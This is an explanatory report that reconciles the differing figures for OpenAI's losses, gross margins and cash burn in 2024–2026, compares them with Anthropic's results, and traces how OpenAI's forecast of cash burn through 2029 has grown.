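# OpenAI's losses, cash burn and projected burn through 2029

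## How large OpenAI's losses are, and what each figure measures

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, sells subscriptions to the chatbot and charges businesses for access to the AI models behind it. Developing and running those models costs far more than the sales bring in, and investors have so far covered the difference. OpenAI is not publicly traded and has never published audited accounts, so what outsiders know of its finances comes almost entirely from leaks and from investor documents that journalists have seen.

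Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 loss at about $38.5bn, $21bn or $8bn. All three figures come from the same audited accounts, which the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and described in June 2026. None is a mistake, because they measure different things.

### 2024: a "$5bn loss" that was neither the operating loss nor the cash

In 2024, OpenAI had revenue of $3.7bn and total costs and expenses of $12.48bn, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The difference, $8.78bn, is the operating loss, which excludes interest and changes in the value of financial instruments. Interest and other small items brought the net loss to $8.84bn.

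The familiar $5bn figure appears one line lower. OpenAI assigned $3.74bn of the net loss to what the accounts call "noncontrolling members capital", which left $5.09bn as the net loss attributable to OpenAI. Zitron found this step unclear and described it as a removal of costs. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, also thought its effect was clear but its meaning obscure. The general accounting rule is ordinary, though. A parent company that controls a business it does not wholly own reports all of that business's loss, then divides the loss between itself and the other owners without removing any costs. The leaked lines do not include the formula for this division, so an outsider cannot say why the other owners bore 42% of the loss in 2024.

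OpenAI's cash burn that year was much smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarizes internal documents obtained by the news site The Information, puts it at about $2bn. Cash burn is the cash a business spends minus the cash it brings in. It includes capital spending, such as equipment purchases, and excludes money raised from investors or lenders.

An operating loss can be several times larger than cash burn because accountants record a cost when a company uses something, whether or not it hands over money. Stock-based pay, for example, counts as an expense at the value of the shares, though no cash leaves the company. The published figures for 2024 do not list such items separately. For 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO* mentions stock-based pay and computing credits from Microsoft, OpenAI's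 long-standing backer, and these probably explain much of the $6.8bn gap in 2024 too. The "$5bn loss" is a poor measure of either figure, since it is $3.7bn less than the operating loss and about $3bn more than the cash burned.

### 2025: from $20.92bn to $60.35bn to $38.53bn

In 2025, revenue rose to $13.07bn and total costs rose to about $34bn. Research and development was the largest cost, at $19.18bn. The operating loss was $20.92bn, which press reports round to $21bn. Of the three figures, this is the one that measures how the business itself performed.

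A charge of $41.55bn appears below that line. Zitron attributes it to OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit entity and to changes in the "fair value" of convertible interests and of a warrant liability. The Financial Times explained that OpenAI's investors held convertible interest rights instead of ordinary shares until late 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). US accounting rules class such rights as liabilities and require the company to restate them periodically at their current value.

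Suppose an investor paid $1bn for rights that are now worth $3bn. The company books the $2bn increase as a loss, although it has paid out nothing. OpenAI's valuation rose steeply in 2025, which made the rights more valuable and increased the loss on them.

The operating loss and the charge total $62.47bn. The net loss for the year was $60.35bn, so interest and other items must have offset about $2.1bn. OpenAI assigned $21.82bn of the net loss to other owners, $17.87bn of it to noncontrolling members capital and $3.95bn to "redeemable noncontrolling interests". The remaining $38.53bn is the loss reported in headlines.

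The $38.53bn loss for 2025 includes only part of the $41.55bn paper charge. The charge enters the accounts before the loss is split among owners, so part of it is allocated to the other owners. Subtracting the full charge from the $38.53bn would wrongly show a profit of about $3bn.

The growth rate also depends on which loss is measured. The attributable net loss grew nearly eightfold between 2024 and 2025, as Zitron reports in his headline, while the operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4 and revenue by a factor of 3.5. The operating loss therefore fell from about 237% of revenue to 160%.

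### Where the $8bn comes from

The lowest figure for OpenAI's losses, $8bn, comes from one unnamed person whom the Financial Times described as familiar with the matter. It excludes a charge of roughly $30bn, which the person said came from the revaluation of investor rights, and other non-cash expenses such as stock-based pay and the Microsoft computing credits.

The published figures are not enough to reproduce this sum exactly. The "roughly $30bn" does not match the $41.55bn in the accounts. It may be the part of the charge left with OpenAI after the split, but neither Zitron nor the Financial Times confirms that. Subtracting $30bn from $38.5bn also leaves $8.5bn, so only $0.5bn remains for the whole year's stock-based pay and credits. That is too little, because stock-based pay alone seems to have been around $1bn a quarter early in 2025.

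Starting from the operating loss makes more sense. The $20.92bn operating loss exceeds the $8bn cash burn by about $12.9bn, which would have to be costs that used no cash. That is a large amount, but OpenAI was paying its staff heavily in shares and using Microsoft's credits for some of its computing.

The operating loss of about $8bn is also consistent with The Decoder's separate summary, which gives cash burn of about $8bn for 2025. The Information's *OpenAI's First Half Results* gave a burn of $2.5bn on revenue of $4.3bn for the first six months, so OpenAI must have burned about $5.5bn in the second half. The two measures are related but different, because cash burn also depends on capital spending and on when bills fall due. For example, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64bn at the end of 2025. A computing bill adds to the operating loss when OpenAI uses the machines, but to cash burn only when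 OpenAI pays it.

$8bn is a fair estimate of the cash that OpenAI used in 2025, but it understates what the company cost to run. It leaves out staff pay in shares, which existing shareholders bear by owning a smaller part of the company. It also leaves out computing paid for with credits, which OpenAI will have to pay for in cash once the credits run out.

### The first three quarters of 2026

No audited accounts for 2026 exist yet, only quarterly results that OpenAI gave to investors. The first quarter is the best documented. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, citing The Information, reports an operating loss of $9.3bn, including more than $2.3bn in stock-based pay, and a cash burn of $3.7bn. The net loss was more than $21.3bn, including $12.4bn from revaluing investor rights.

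That last item is the same kind of charge as the one in 2025, and it made up more than half of the quarter's net loss. It had already recurred when the Financial Times' source said in June 2026, the same month as this report, that OpenAI did not expect the 2025 charge to recur after the restructuring. The source may have meant only the instruments of the old structure. Because of such charges, OpenAI's quarterly net loss partly reflects changes in its valuation.

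For later quarters, the reports use OpenAI's preferred measure, the adjusted operating loss, which excludes stock-based pay. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites documents seen by the Wall Street Journal that put this loss at $10.1bn on revenue of $6.7bn in the second quarter, and at $10.9bn on revenue of $10bn in the third.

OpenAI's losses are larger when stock-based pay is included. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* gives a second-quarter loss of $12.3bn, a figure that also comes from the Journal. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of about $13.5bn for the third quarter.

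OpenAI's adjusted operating margin, the adjusted loss as a percentage of revenue, improved from -150% in the second quarter to -109% in the third, even though the loss grew by $0.8bn. The loss grew because adjusted costs, calculated by adding the loss to revenue, rose by $4.1bn, from $16.8bn to $20.9bn, while revenue rose by $3.3bn. The margin improved because revenue grew by almost half and costs by only about a quarter.

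The margin did improve, but each extra dollar of revenue still came with about $1.24 of extra cost. As long as that figure stays above $1, the loss will keep growing even if the margin improves. The second quarter was also unusually bad, which makes the improvement since then look larger. Excluding stock-based pay, the first-quarter operating loss was about $7bn, a margin of -123%. The margin improved by 14 points between the first and third quarters, compared with 41 points between the second and third.

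OpenAI's operating losses over the nine months total $35.1bn, compared with $20.92bn for the whole of 2025. Anthropic, its closest rival, had an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96bn. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's loss for that quarter exceeded all of Anthropic's operating losses since it was founded. The two companies' revenues are less comparable because they book sales through partners differently. Anthropic includes what cloud companies sell on its behalf, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales.

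OpenAI's cash burn was relatively low in 2025, but the company now expects to burn $45bn in 2026, according to The Information. It burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, so the forecast implies about $41bn over the remaining three, which would close most of the gap between cash burn and the operating loss.

### How far to trust the leaked accounts

Zitron shared the figures with the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter. OpenAI declined to comment. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) reserved judgment on numbers she had not personally seen.

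The separate leaks agree fairly well. The Decoder reported 2025 revenue of $13.1bn, and Zitron's documents, which appeared later, gave $13.07bn. The third quarter of 2026 allows a stricter check. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, gives stock-based pay of $2.6bn for the quarter. Adding this to the adjusted loss of $10.9bn gives exactly the $13.5bn that the Financial Times reported three weeks later.

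Sources differ on how much cash OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Zitron's documents show just over $50bn of assets, almost half of them in cash, or roughly $25bn. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* gives $40bn, but that figure includes marketable securities, which probably explains the difference.

The quarterly figures have weaker support than the annual ones. They come from investor documents and from people who described those documents, and Dey (2026) noted in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* that Reuters could not immediately verify the first-quarter burn. Zitron's report of the annual accounts contains no cash-flow statement and no breakdown of the non-cash costs. A public stock market filing would normally include both, but OpenAI has filed confidentially and, according to The Straits Times'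 *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), has put off any listing until 2027.

Commentators disagree about what the 2025 accounts mean. Zitron called OpenAI's condition "deeply concerning" and the $38.53bn loss "astronomical", and saw no route to profitability. The Pixel Envy blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* credits Zitron with the scoop but rejects his interpretation. It argues that most of the headline loss is an accounting charge that has little to do with what it costs OpenAI to make and sell its products.

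The post adds that the accounts undercut Zitron's own earlier work. In April 2026 he had called revenue of $13bn for 2025 "very unlikely", but the audited figure was $13.07bn. He had also used leaked figures from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to estimate revenue of $2.27bn for the first half of that year.

Pixel Envy is right about the charge and the revenue, but it understates how much the operating loss and cash burn grew. The operating loss rose from $8.78bn to $20.92bn and shrank only relative to revenue, though the post describes it as shrinking. The post also calculates an increase of roughly 60% by comparing $8bn for 2025, which excludes non-cash costs, with $5bn for 2024, which includes them. Measured consistently, cash burn rose from about $2bn to about $8bn. Zitron's alarm is justified even without the $38.53bn figure, because an operating loss of $20.92bn on revenue of $13.07bn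 is very large and includes no revaluation, and the quarterly losses since then have been larger.

Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, and a dash marks a figure that these reports do not give. The adjusted loss for the first quarter of 2026 was calculated by subtraction from the reported figures.

| Period | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss | Net loss, all owners | Net loss attributable to OpenAI | Cash burn |
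|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.70 | – | 8.78 | 8.84 | 5.09 | about 2 |
| 2025 | 13.07 | – | 20.92 | 60.35 | 38.53 | about 8 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | about 7.0 | 9.3 | 21.3 | – | 3.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 12.3 | – | – | – |
| Q3 2026 | 10.0 | 10.9 | about 13.5 | – | – | – |

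## Gross margin and the cost of research

OpenAI's operating loss mixes spending that rises with every sale and spending on research, which the company could in principle cut. Gross margin isolates the first kind. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which accountants call the cost of revenue:

gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue

The audited accounts that Zitron obtained show a cost of revenue of $2.65bn for 2024 and $7.5bn for 2025. The gross margin was therefore 28% in 2024, on revenue of $3.70bn, and 43% in 2025, on revenue of $13.07bn.

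By contrast, The Information reported that OpenAI's "adjusted gross margin" fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder's summary. Successful software companies usually have gross margins above 70%.

OpenAI also tracks a narrower "compute margin", the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users only. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports that this margin rose from roughly 35% in January 2024 to 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it had not released those figures and declined to comment further.

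### Why the margins disagree

Most of the disagreement about gross margin is over how to count the cost of inference (running a trained model) for people who use ChatGPT without paying. A company can treat it as a cost of service or as a form of advertising.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a cost of about $4.5bn for serving paying users in 2025. Subtracting only that cost leaves 66% of revenue, close to the compute margin. The adjusted margin of 33% implies inference costs of about $8.8bn, so it must also include the cost of OpenAI's free users, roughly $4bn.

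The audited cost of revenue is too small to include $8.8bn of inference, and it may also have to include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate. At that rate, the payment would have been about $2.6bn in 2025. Standard accounting counts such a payment as a cost of revenue, as Sevilla and colleagues note, but they exclude it from their own margin because they regard it as a way of dividing profits. Adding $2.6bn to the $4.5bn of inference for paying users gives $7.1bn, only $0.4bn less than the audited figure.

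This is a reconstruction, but it suggests that OpenAI records most of the cost of free use under sales and marketing. Free-user inference could also explain why the audited sales and marketing figure for 2024 is $1.11bn, when The Information first reported $300m. But Microsoft charged OpenAI only $527m under sales and marketing in 2025, which fits badly, because OpenAI would have had to run most free use on other suppliers' machines.

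The adjusted margin appears to be revenue minus all inference and hosting costs, with Microsoft's share left out. The Information's 2024 figures fit this reading, since $2.4bn of inference and hosting costs on revenue of about $4bn gives a margin of about 40%. "Adjusted" usually means that a company has left out stock-based pay or one-off costs, but that would raise the margin, and the adjusted figure for 2025 is 33%, lower than the unadjusted 43%.

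| Measure | What it subtracts from revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited gross margin, calculated from Zitron | Cost of revenue in the accounts | 28% | 43% | – |
| Adjusted gross margin, from The Decoder | Apparently inference for all users | 40% | 33% | 39% |
| Compute margin, from Muppidi | Inference for paying users | 52% (year end) | about 70% (October) | – |

The most recent leaked gross margin is 39%, for the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% according to The Decoder. Of the three measures, the adjusted margin is probably the best guide to whether the business can support itself. Free use is OpenAI's main way of finding subscribers, so a margin that excludes its cost overstates profitability.

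### Where the $34bn went

Research and development made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, cost of revenue 22%, sales and marketing 17%, and administration 5%. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

| Cost | 2024 | 2025 | Charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
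| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total | 12.48 | 33.98 | 17.21 |

Research spending grew more slowly than revenue, falling from 211% of revenue to 147%. Sales and marketing spending grew fivefold, faster than any other line item, as one would expect if it includes the cost of a growing free service.

Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2bn, which was about half of OpenAI's costs and more than its entire revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that these charges made up 81% of the cost of revenue and 55% of research and development. Microsoft and SoftBank, both large shareholders, also paid OpenAI $303m and $867m respectively, together about 9% of its revenue.

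Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's research spending in 2025 included $8.3bn for AI chips and $0.6bn for networking and other computing costs. They added $4.6bn for staff, about $1bn for data and $0.4bn for offices and administration, for a total of about $15bn. The audited total, which leaked later, was $4bn higher. Zitron thinks Microsoft's $10.59bn research charge is most likely the cost of training models. If he is right, computing was at least 55% of research spending, even without counting other suppliers.

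Little of OpenAI's research computing goes into the training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5bn on computing for research and about $2bn on inference. Of the research spending, it estimated that only about $500m went on the final training runs of all the models OpenAI released. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. To estimate the cost of the final run for GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

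The 2024 totals come from investor documents that still relied on projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also found low shares for final runs in share-sale documents from two Chinese developers. Final runs made up 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

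Inference made up less than a third of OpenAI's spending on research chips and inference in 2024, but about half in the 2025 estimates, which are $8.3bn for research chips and $8.8bn for inference. Their sum of about $17bn is consistent with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which puts OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 at about $50bn, roughly triple the 2025 budget.

### Would OpenAI be profitable if it stopped training models?

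OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even without any research and development, contrary to the claim, often made by defenders of its finances, that it would be profitable if it stopped developing new models. It would have come fairly close to breaking even, with costs of $14.8bn against revenue of $13.07bn, a loss of $1.73bn. The same calculation for 2024 gives a loss of $0.97bn. As a share of revenue, the loss without research halved, from 26% to 13%.

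Leaving out stock-based pay as well would turn the loss into a profit of about $0.7bn. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's share awards at $6bn in 2025 and assigned 40% of them, or $2.4bn, to running the products. But without those awards, OpenAI would have to keep its remaining staff without giving them shares, or pay them in cash instead.

All of this assumes that OpenAI closes its research operation entirely. Cancelling only the final training runs would have reduced the 2025 operating loss of $20.92bn by about $0.8bn, if those runs took the same proportion of spending as in 2024.

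A company that stopped research would keep its gross margin for some months and then start losing sales, because customers pay for a model that is among the best available and can switch to a rival's. Any estimate of lasting profit should therefore include the cost of staying competitive.

### Does each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful version of the argument, treating each model as a separate investment. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* describes his example of a company that trains a model for $100m in 2023 and earns $200m from it in 2024, while spending $1bn on the next one. The second model earns $2bn in 2025, when the company spends $10bn on a third. Each model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company loses $100m in 2023, $800m in 2024 and $8bn in 2025.

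The example leaves out the cost of serving users, which at OpenAI's margins determines whether a model pays for itself. A model does so only if its lifetime revenue multiplied by the gross margin is at least the cost of developing it. Revenue therefore has to reach about three times the development cost at a 33% margin, 2.3 times at 43%, and 1.4 times at 70%. Amodei's factor of two is enough only if the margin is at least 50%.

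Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they counted all its revenue from those four months, about $6bn. Inference cost about $4bn, leaving a gross profit of $2bn, a margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit, and after paying Microsoft its share of revenue, OpenAI made a loss.

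OpenAI spent an estimated $5bn on research in the four months before GPT-5's launch. The model's $2bn of gross profit therefore recovered about 40% of its development cost. Even the 70% compute margin would have yielded only $4.2bn. Applying the same research share to the $19.18bn in the audited accounts would raise the research bill to $6.7bn and widen the gap.

GPT-5 failed to earn back $5bn largely because its life was so short. At $0.5bn of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months, but it had four, and according to the authors Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. They compare such models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly, whose owner has to extract its value before a competitor makes it obsolete.

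The choice of a four-month research window is arbitrary, as the authors admit. Some of the work behind GPT-5 came earlier, and some of the work done in those months will help later models. When they extended the period to include three months of its successor, GPT-5.2, gross profit rose to about $4bn and research costs to more than $7bn. The models together still fell short of breaking even, though by a smaller proportion.

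Amodei's argument explains how a company can lose more each year while its products become better investments, but not when the losses will end. In his example, they end once the company stops multiplying its training budget by ten. A company can safely do that only if its rivals slow down too, or if customers stop caring which model is best.

### Falling costs and falling prices

The cost of running a model of a given quality keeps falling, which should raise margins. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the rise in OpenAI's compute margin to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and a more expensive subscription tier.

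Competition lowers gross margin by pushing prices down. Suppose OpenAI charges $1 for a unit of use that costs 60 cents to serve, a margin of 40%. If the cost halves to 30 cents, the margin rises to 70%. If a rival then forces the price down to 50 cents, the margin falls back to 40%, and OpenAI must sell twice as many units to earn the same revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been cutting prices. Dina cites Bloomberg's report that "aggressive price cuts" helped revive OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic estimated price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600m off its revenue between the second and third quarters. But low prices are poor evidence of low costs. A reader commenting on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* pointed out that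 the Chinese company DeepSeek's much-cited price of $0.87 per million output tokens (fragments of words) was a temporary 75% discount.

Total inference spending can also rise while each answer gets cheaper, because people use the models more. OpenAI's inference bill quadrupled in 2025 while revenue grew 3.5-fold, which alone would cut a 40% margin to about 32%. Part of the increase came from computing that OpenAI bought at short notice and at higher prices when demand exceeded its forecasts.

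### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic faces the same research race and price cuts, yet its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $567m, only about 3% of revenue. That loss included about $2bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5bn, a margin of 15%, compared with OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9bn.

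The companies' different treatment of partner sales cannot account for a gap of more than $13bn, because it does not change profit. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while recording only the developer's share gives $80 of revenue. Anthropic's method therefore raises its reported revenue and brings its percentage margins closer to zero.

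Anthropic only recently began earning more revenue than OpenAI per dollar spent on computing. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $4.38bn on computing and infrastructure and earned $2.55bn, or 58 cents per dollar, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. OpenAI earned about 76 cents per dollar that year, if Epoch AI's estimates of its computing costs are right. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning $2.08 per dollar. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO* that this figure includes the cost of training new models. Free users probably explain part of the difference between the companies, since much of OpenAI's inference earns nothing directly, whereas 79% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so more use normally brings in more money.

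Anthropic's near break-even may not last. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because it bought $5bn of expensive short-term capacity, much as OpenAI had in 2025. Zitron's site, Where's Your Ed At, had earlier attributed Anthropic's expected second-quarter profit entirely to a two-month discount on computing from Elon Musk. Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

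## How the forecast of cash burn through 2029 has changed

OpenAI gives investors a cash forecast for each year to 2030, and The Information obtained three versions of it, from early 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. The table shows the forecasts in billions of dollars, as summarized by The Decoder. A minus sign marks cash burn and a plus sign marks a surplus. The totals are sums of the rounded yearly figures.

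| Year | Early 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (actual) |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Total, 2025–2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $35bn through 2029. By September the forecast had risen to $115bn, The Information reported. Five months later it was about $226bn.

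Most of both increases were in the projected burn for 2028 and 2029, which made up $56bn of the $82bn that OpenAI added in September 2025 and $81bn of the $110bn it added in February 2026. The projected date of the first surplus also moved from 2029 to 2030.

The forecast for 2030 hardly changed. The February version therefore requires cash flow to improve by $90bn in one year, from a burn of $51bn in 2029 to a surplus of $39bn in 2030. The early 2025 version required an improvement of only $29bn between those years.

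### What drove the two increases

OpenAI's forecast rose in September 2025 mainly because of computing costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI expected to spend more than $9bn on training models that year, about $2bn over budget, and $19bn in 2026. Inference costs could exceed $150bn by 2030. OpenAI also planned to invest nearly $100bn in its own data centres and custom chips by 2030, to depend less on cloud companies and eventually pay less for computing.

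OpenAI's plan to build its own data centres could explain why the forecast burn rose in the middle years but changed little in the final year, since the company would pay for the data centres years before it saved on rent. The Decoder also lists $20bn of extra stock-based pay through 2030, but that would not raise the cash burn.

In February 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665bn on training and running models through 2030. Training was the largest item, at nearly $440bn. The training budget for 2026 rose by $13bn to $32bn, while the forecast burn for that year rose by $8bn. OpenAI also lowered its expected gross margin to between 52% and 67%, having earlier aimed for 70% by 2029.

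OpenAI raised its revenue forecast both times it raised its burn forecast, so weaker expected sales don't explain the higher burn. In September it raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by about 15%, to $200bn. In February it raised the total through 2030 by about 27%, but left 2026 at $30bn and raised 2027 only from $60bn to about $62bn. Nearly all the extra revenue was therefore expected in 2028 or later.

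OpenAI raised its forecasts of 2030 revenue and spending by almost the same amount. Expected revenue rose from roughly $174bn in early 2025 to $200bn in September and about $283bn in February, where the last figure is the sum of the forecast's lines of business. Expected spending, calculated as revenue minus the expected surplus, rose from about $133bn to $162bn and then $244bn. Revenue therefore grew by about $109bn and spending by about $111bn, and the surplus stayed at about $40bn in all three forecasts. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. OpenAI seems to fit its spending to a target surplus, although no source confirms this.

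### May and July 2026: a different window

Later leaks cover 2026 to 2030, so their totals cannot be compared directly with the earlier $115bn and $226bn. They leave out 2025, when OpenAI burned $8bn, and include 2030, for which the earlier forecasts showed a surplus.

*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) compares two of these forecasts. In May 2026, OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of about $305bn over five years. In July, it projected $278bn in a presentation for a computing deal. The Financial Times later saw the presentation, which put revenue at about $840bn over the period, including $350bn in 2030, and spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856bn.

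The July forecast of $278bn, which Stan calls an improvement, is $27bn lower than May's but $99bn higher than February's, which totals $179bn over the same five years. The increase of about $126bn between February and May was larger than either of the earlier revisions.

Part of that increase could come from a change of definition, because the February figures are for "cash burn" and the later ones for "free cash flow". Both terms usually refer to cash from operations minus capital spending. OpenAI's plans for data centres and chips were among the reported reasons for its higher burn in September 2025, which suggests that the earlier forecasts also included capital spending. But no published account confirms that OpenAI calculated the figures in the same way.

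No yearly breakdown of the July forecast has leaked, so its total through 2029 is unknown. The burn from 2025 to 2029 would be about $325bn if OpenAI still expected a $39bn surplus in 2030, or $286bn if it expected only to break even that year, both well above $226bn.

### How compute spending can rise while burn falls

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's compute commitments at about $1.4tn over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600bn by 2030, which looked like a retreat at the time. Later targets have been higher than $600bn.

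| Amount | When OpenAI gave it | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $1.4tn | November 2025 | eight years | announced commitments |
| about $600bn | February 2026 | to 2030 | compute |
| $665bn | February 2026 | to 2030 | training and running models |
| $856bn | July 2026 | 2026–2030 | compute and infrastructure |
| about $750bn | earlier in 2026, reported in December | to 2030 | compute |

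Stan notes that the $856bn may cover more than the $600bn did, since it includes infrastructure. The $750bn is probably not a cut from the $856bn either. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes it to a forecast that OpenAI gave investors "earlier this year". That forecast may predate the July presentation or leave out infrastructure.

The $1.4tn averages $175bn a year, and the $856bn averages $171bn. By July, OpenAI was therefore planning to spend about as much each year as under the commitments it had seemed to scale back in February.

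The sources also disagree about whether OpenAI has to spend this money. 金融界 describes the $750bn as planned spending, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, and 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, call it commitments. The Decoder presents the $665bn as a spending forecast, but 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, reports that OpenAI disclosed it to shareholders as purchase commitments to cloud companies at the end of 2025, most of them not on its balance sheet. OpenAI could abandon a plan if sales disappointed, but it would have to pay for or renegotiate a commitment.

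The forecast burn fell between May and July, even though the compute bill was by then far above February's target. A higher revenue forecast is one way this can happen. For example, if OpenAI adds $100bn to its compute budget and $120bn to its revenue forecast, its forecast burn falls by $20bn.

Another reason, according to Stan, is that partners pay for much of the construction. If OpenAI builds a $10bn data centre itself, it spends the $10bn during construction. If a partner builds it and charges OpenAI $2.5bn a year for five years, OpenAI pays only $2.5bn in the first year, but $12.5bn in total. If the data centre opens in 2029, most of that rent falls after 2030, outside the forecast.

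Partners' money seems to affect when OpenAI pays for compute more than how much it pays in total. If OpenAI paid the whole $856bn compute bill itself, the bill would exceed its expected revenue by $16bn. The remaining $262bn of burn, about $52bn a year, would have to cover staff, marketing, Microsoft's share of revenue and all other costs. That is plausible for a company of the size OpenAI expects to be, so the July totals are consistent with OpenAI paying for nearly all of this compute itself by 2030. OpenAI's revenue and compute forecasts from May have not leaked, so outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

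### December 2026: $45bn this year and $40bn next year

The latest forecast covers only two years and puts cash burn in 2026 at $45bn, 80% above the $25bn that OpenAI forecast in February. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Ehsan attributes the overrun to infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a consumer device in development and tougher competition.

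OpenAI expects to burn another $40bn in 2027, $17bn less than it forecast in February, so the two-year total has barely changed, from $82bn to $85bn. Forecast burn plus forecast revenue, a rough measure of planned spending, suggests that OpenAI did not simply bring forward spending it had planned for 2027. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2026, February forecast | 2026, December forecast | 2027, February forecast | 2027, December forecast |
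|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 35 | 62 | 105 |
| Cash burn | 25 | 45 | 57 | 40 |
| Implied spending | 55 | 80 | 119 | 145 |

OpenAI's implied spending for 2027 rose by $26bn, about as much as the 2026 figure did. It would have fallen if OpenAI had only moved spending forward. Over the two years, OpenAI now plans to spend about $51bn more than it planned in February. It expects $48bn of extra revenue to cover nearly all of the increase, with about $43bn of that revenue coming in 2027.

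The 2027 burn therefore depends on revenue tripling, from $35bn to $105bn. If revenue only doubled, to $70bn, and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $75bn. But serving fewer customers would reduce direct costs by about $21bn, at the 39% gross margin of early 2026, and the burn would be about $54bn. Long-term computing contracts make the higher figure more likely, because OpenAI would owe at least part of the rent whether or not customers used the machines.

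### Annualised revenue: $50bn or $70bn?

Annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is the best clue to whether revenue can triple. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached almost $70bn, but on 8 October the Financial Times put it at nearly $50bn.

The $50bn figure uses OpenAI's own accounting for partner sales. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, the $70bn figure was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method, which counts those sales in full.

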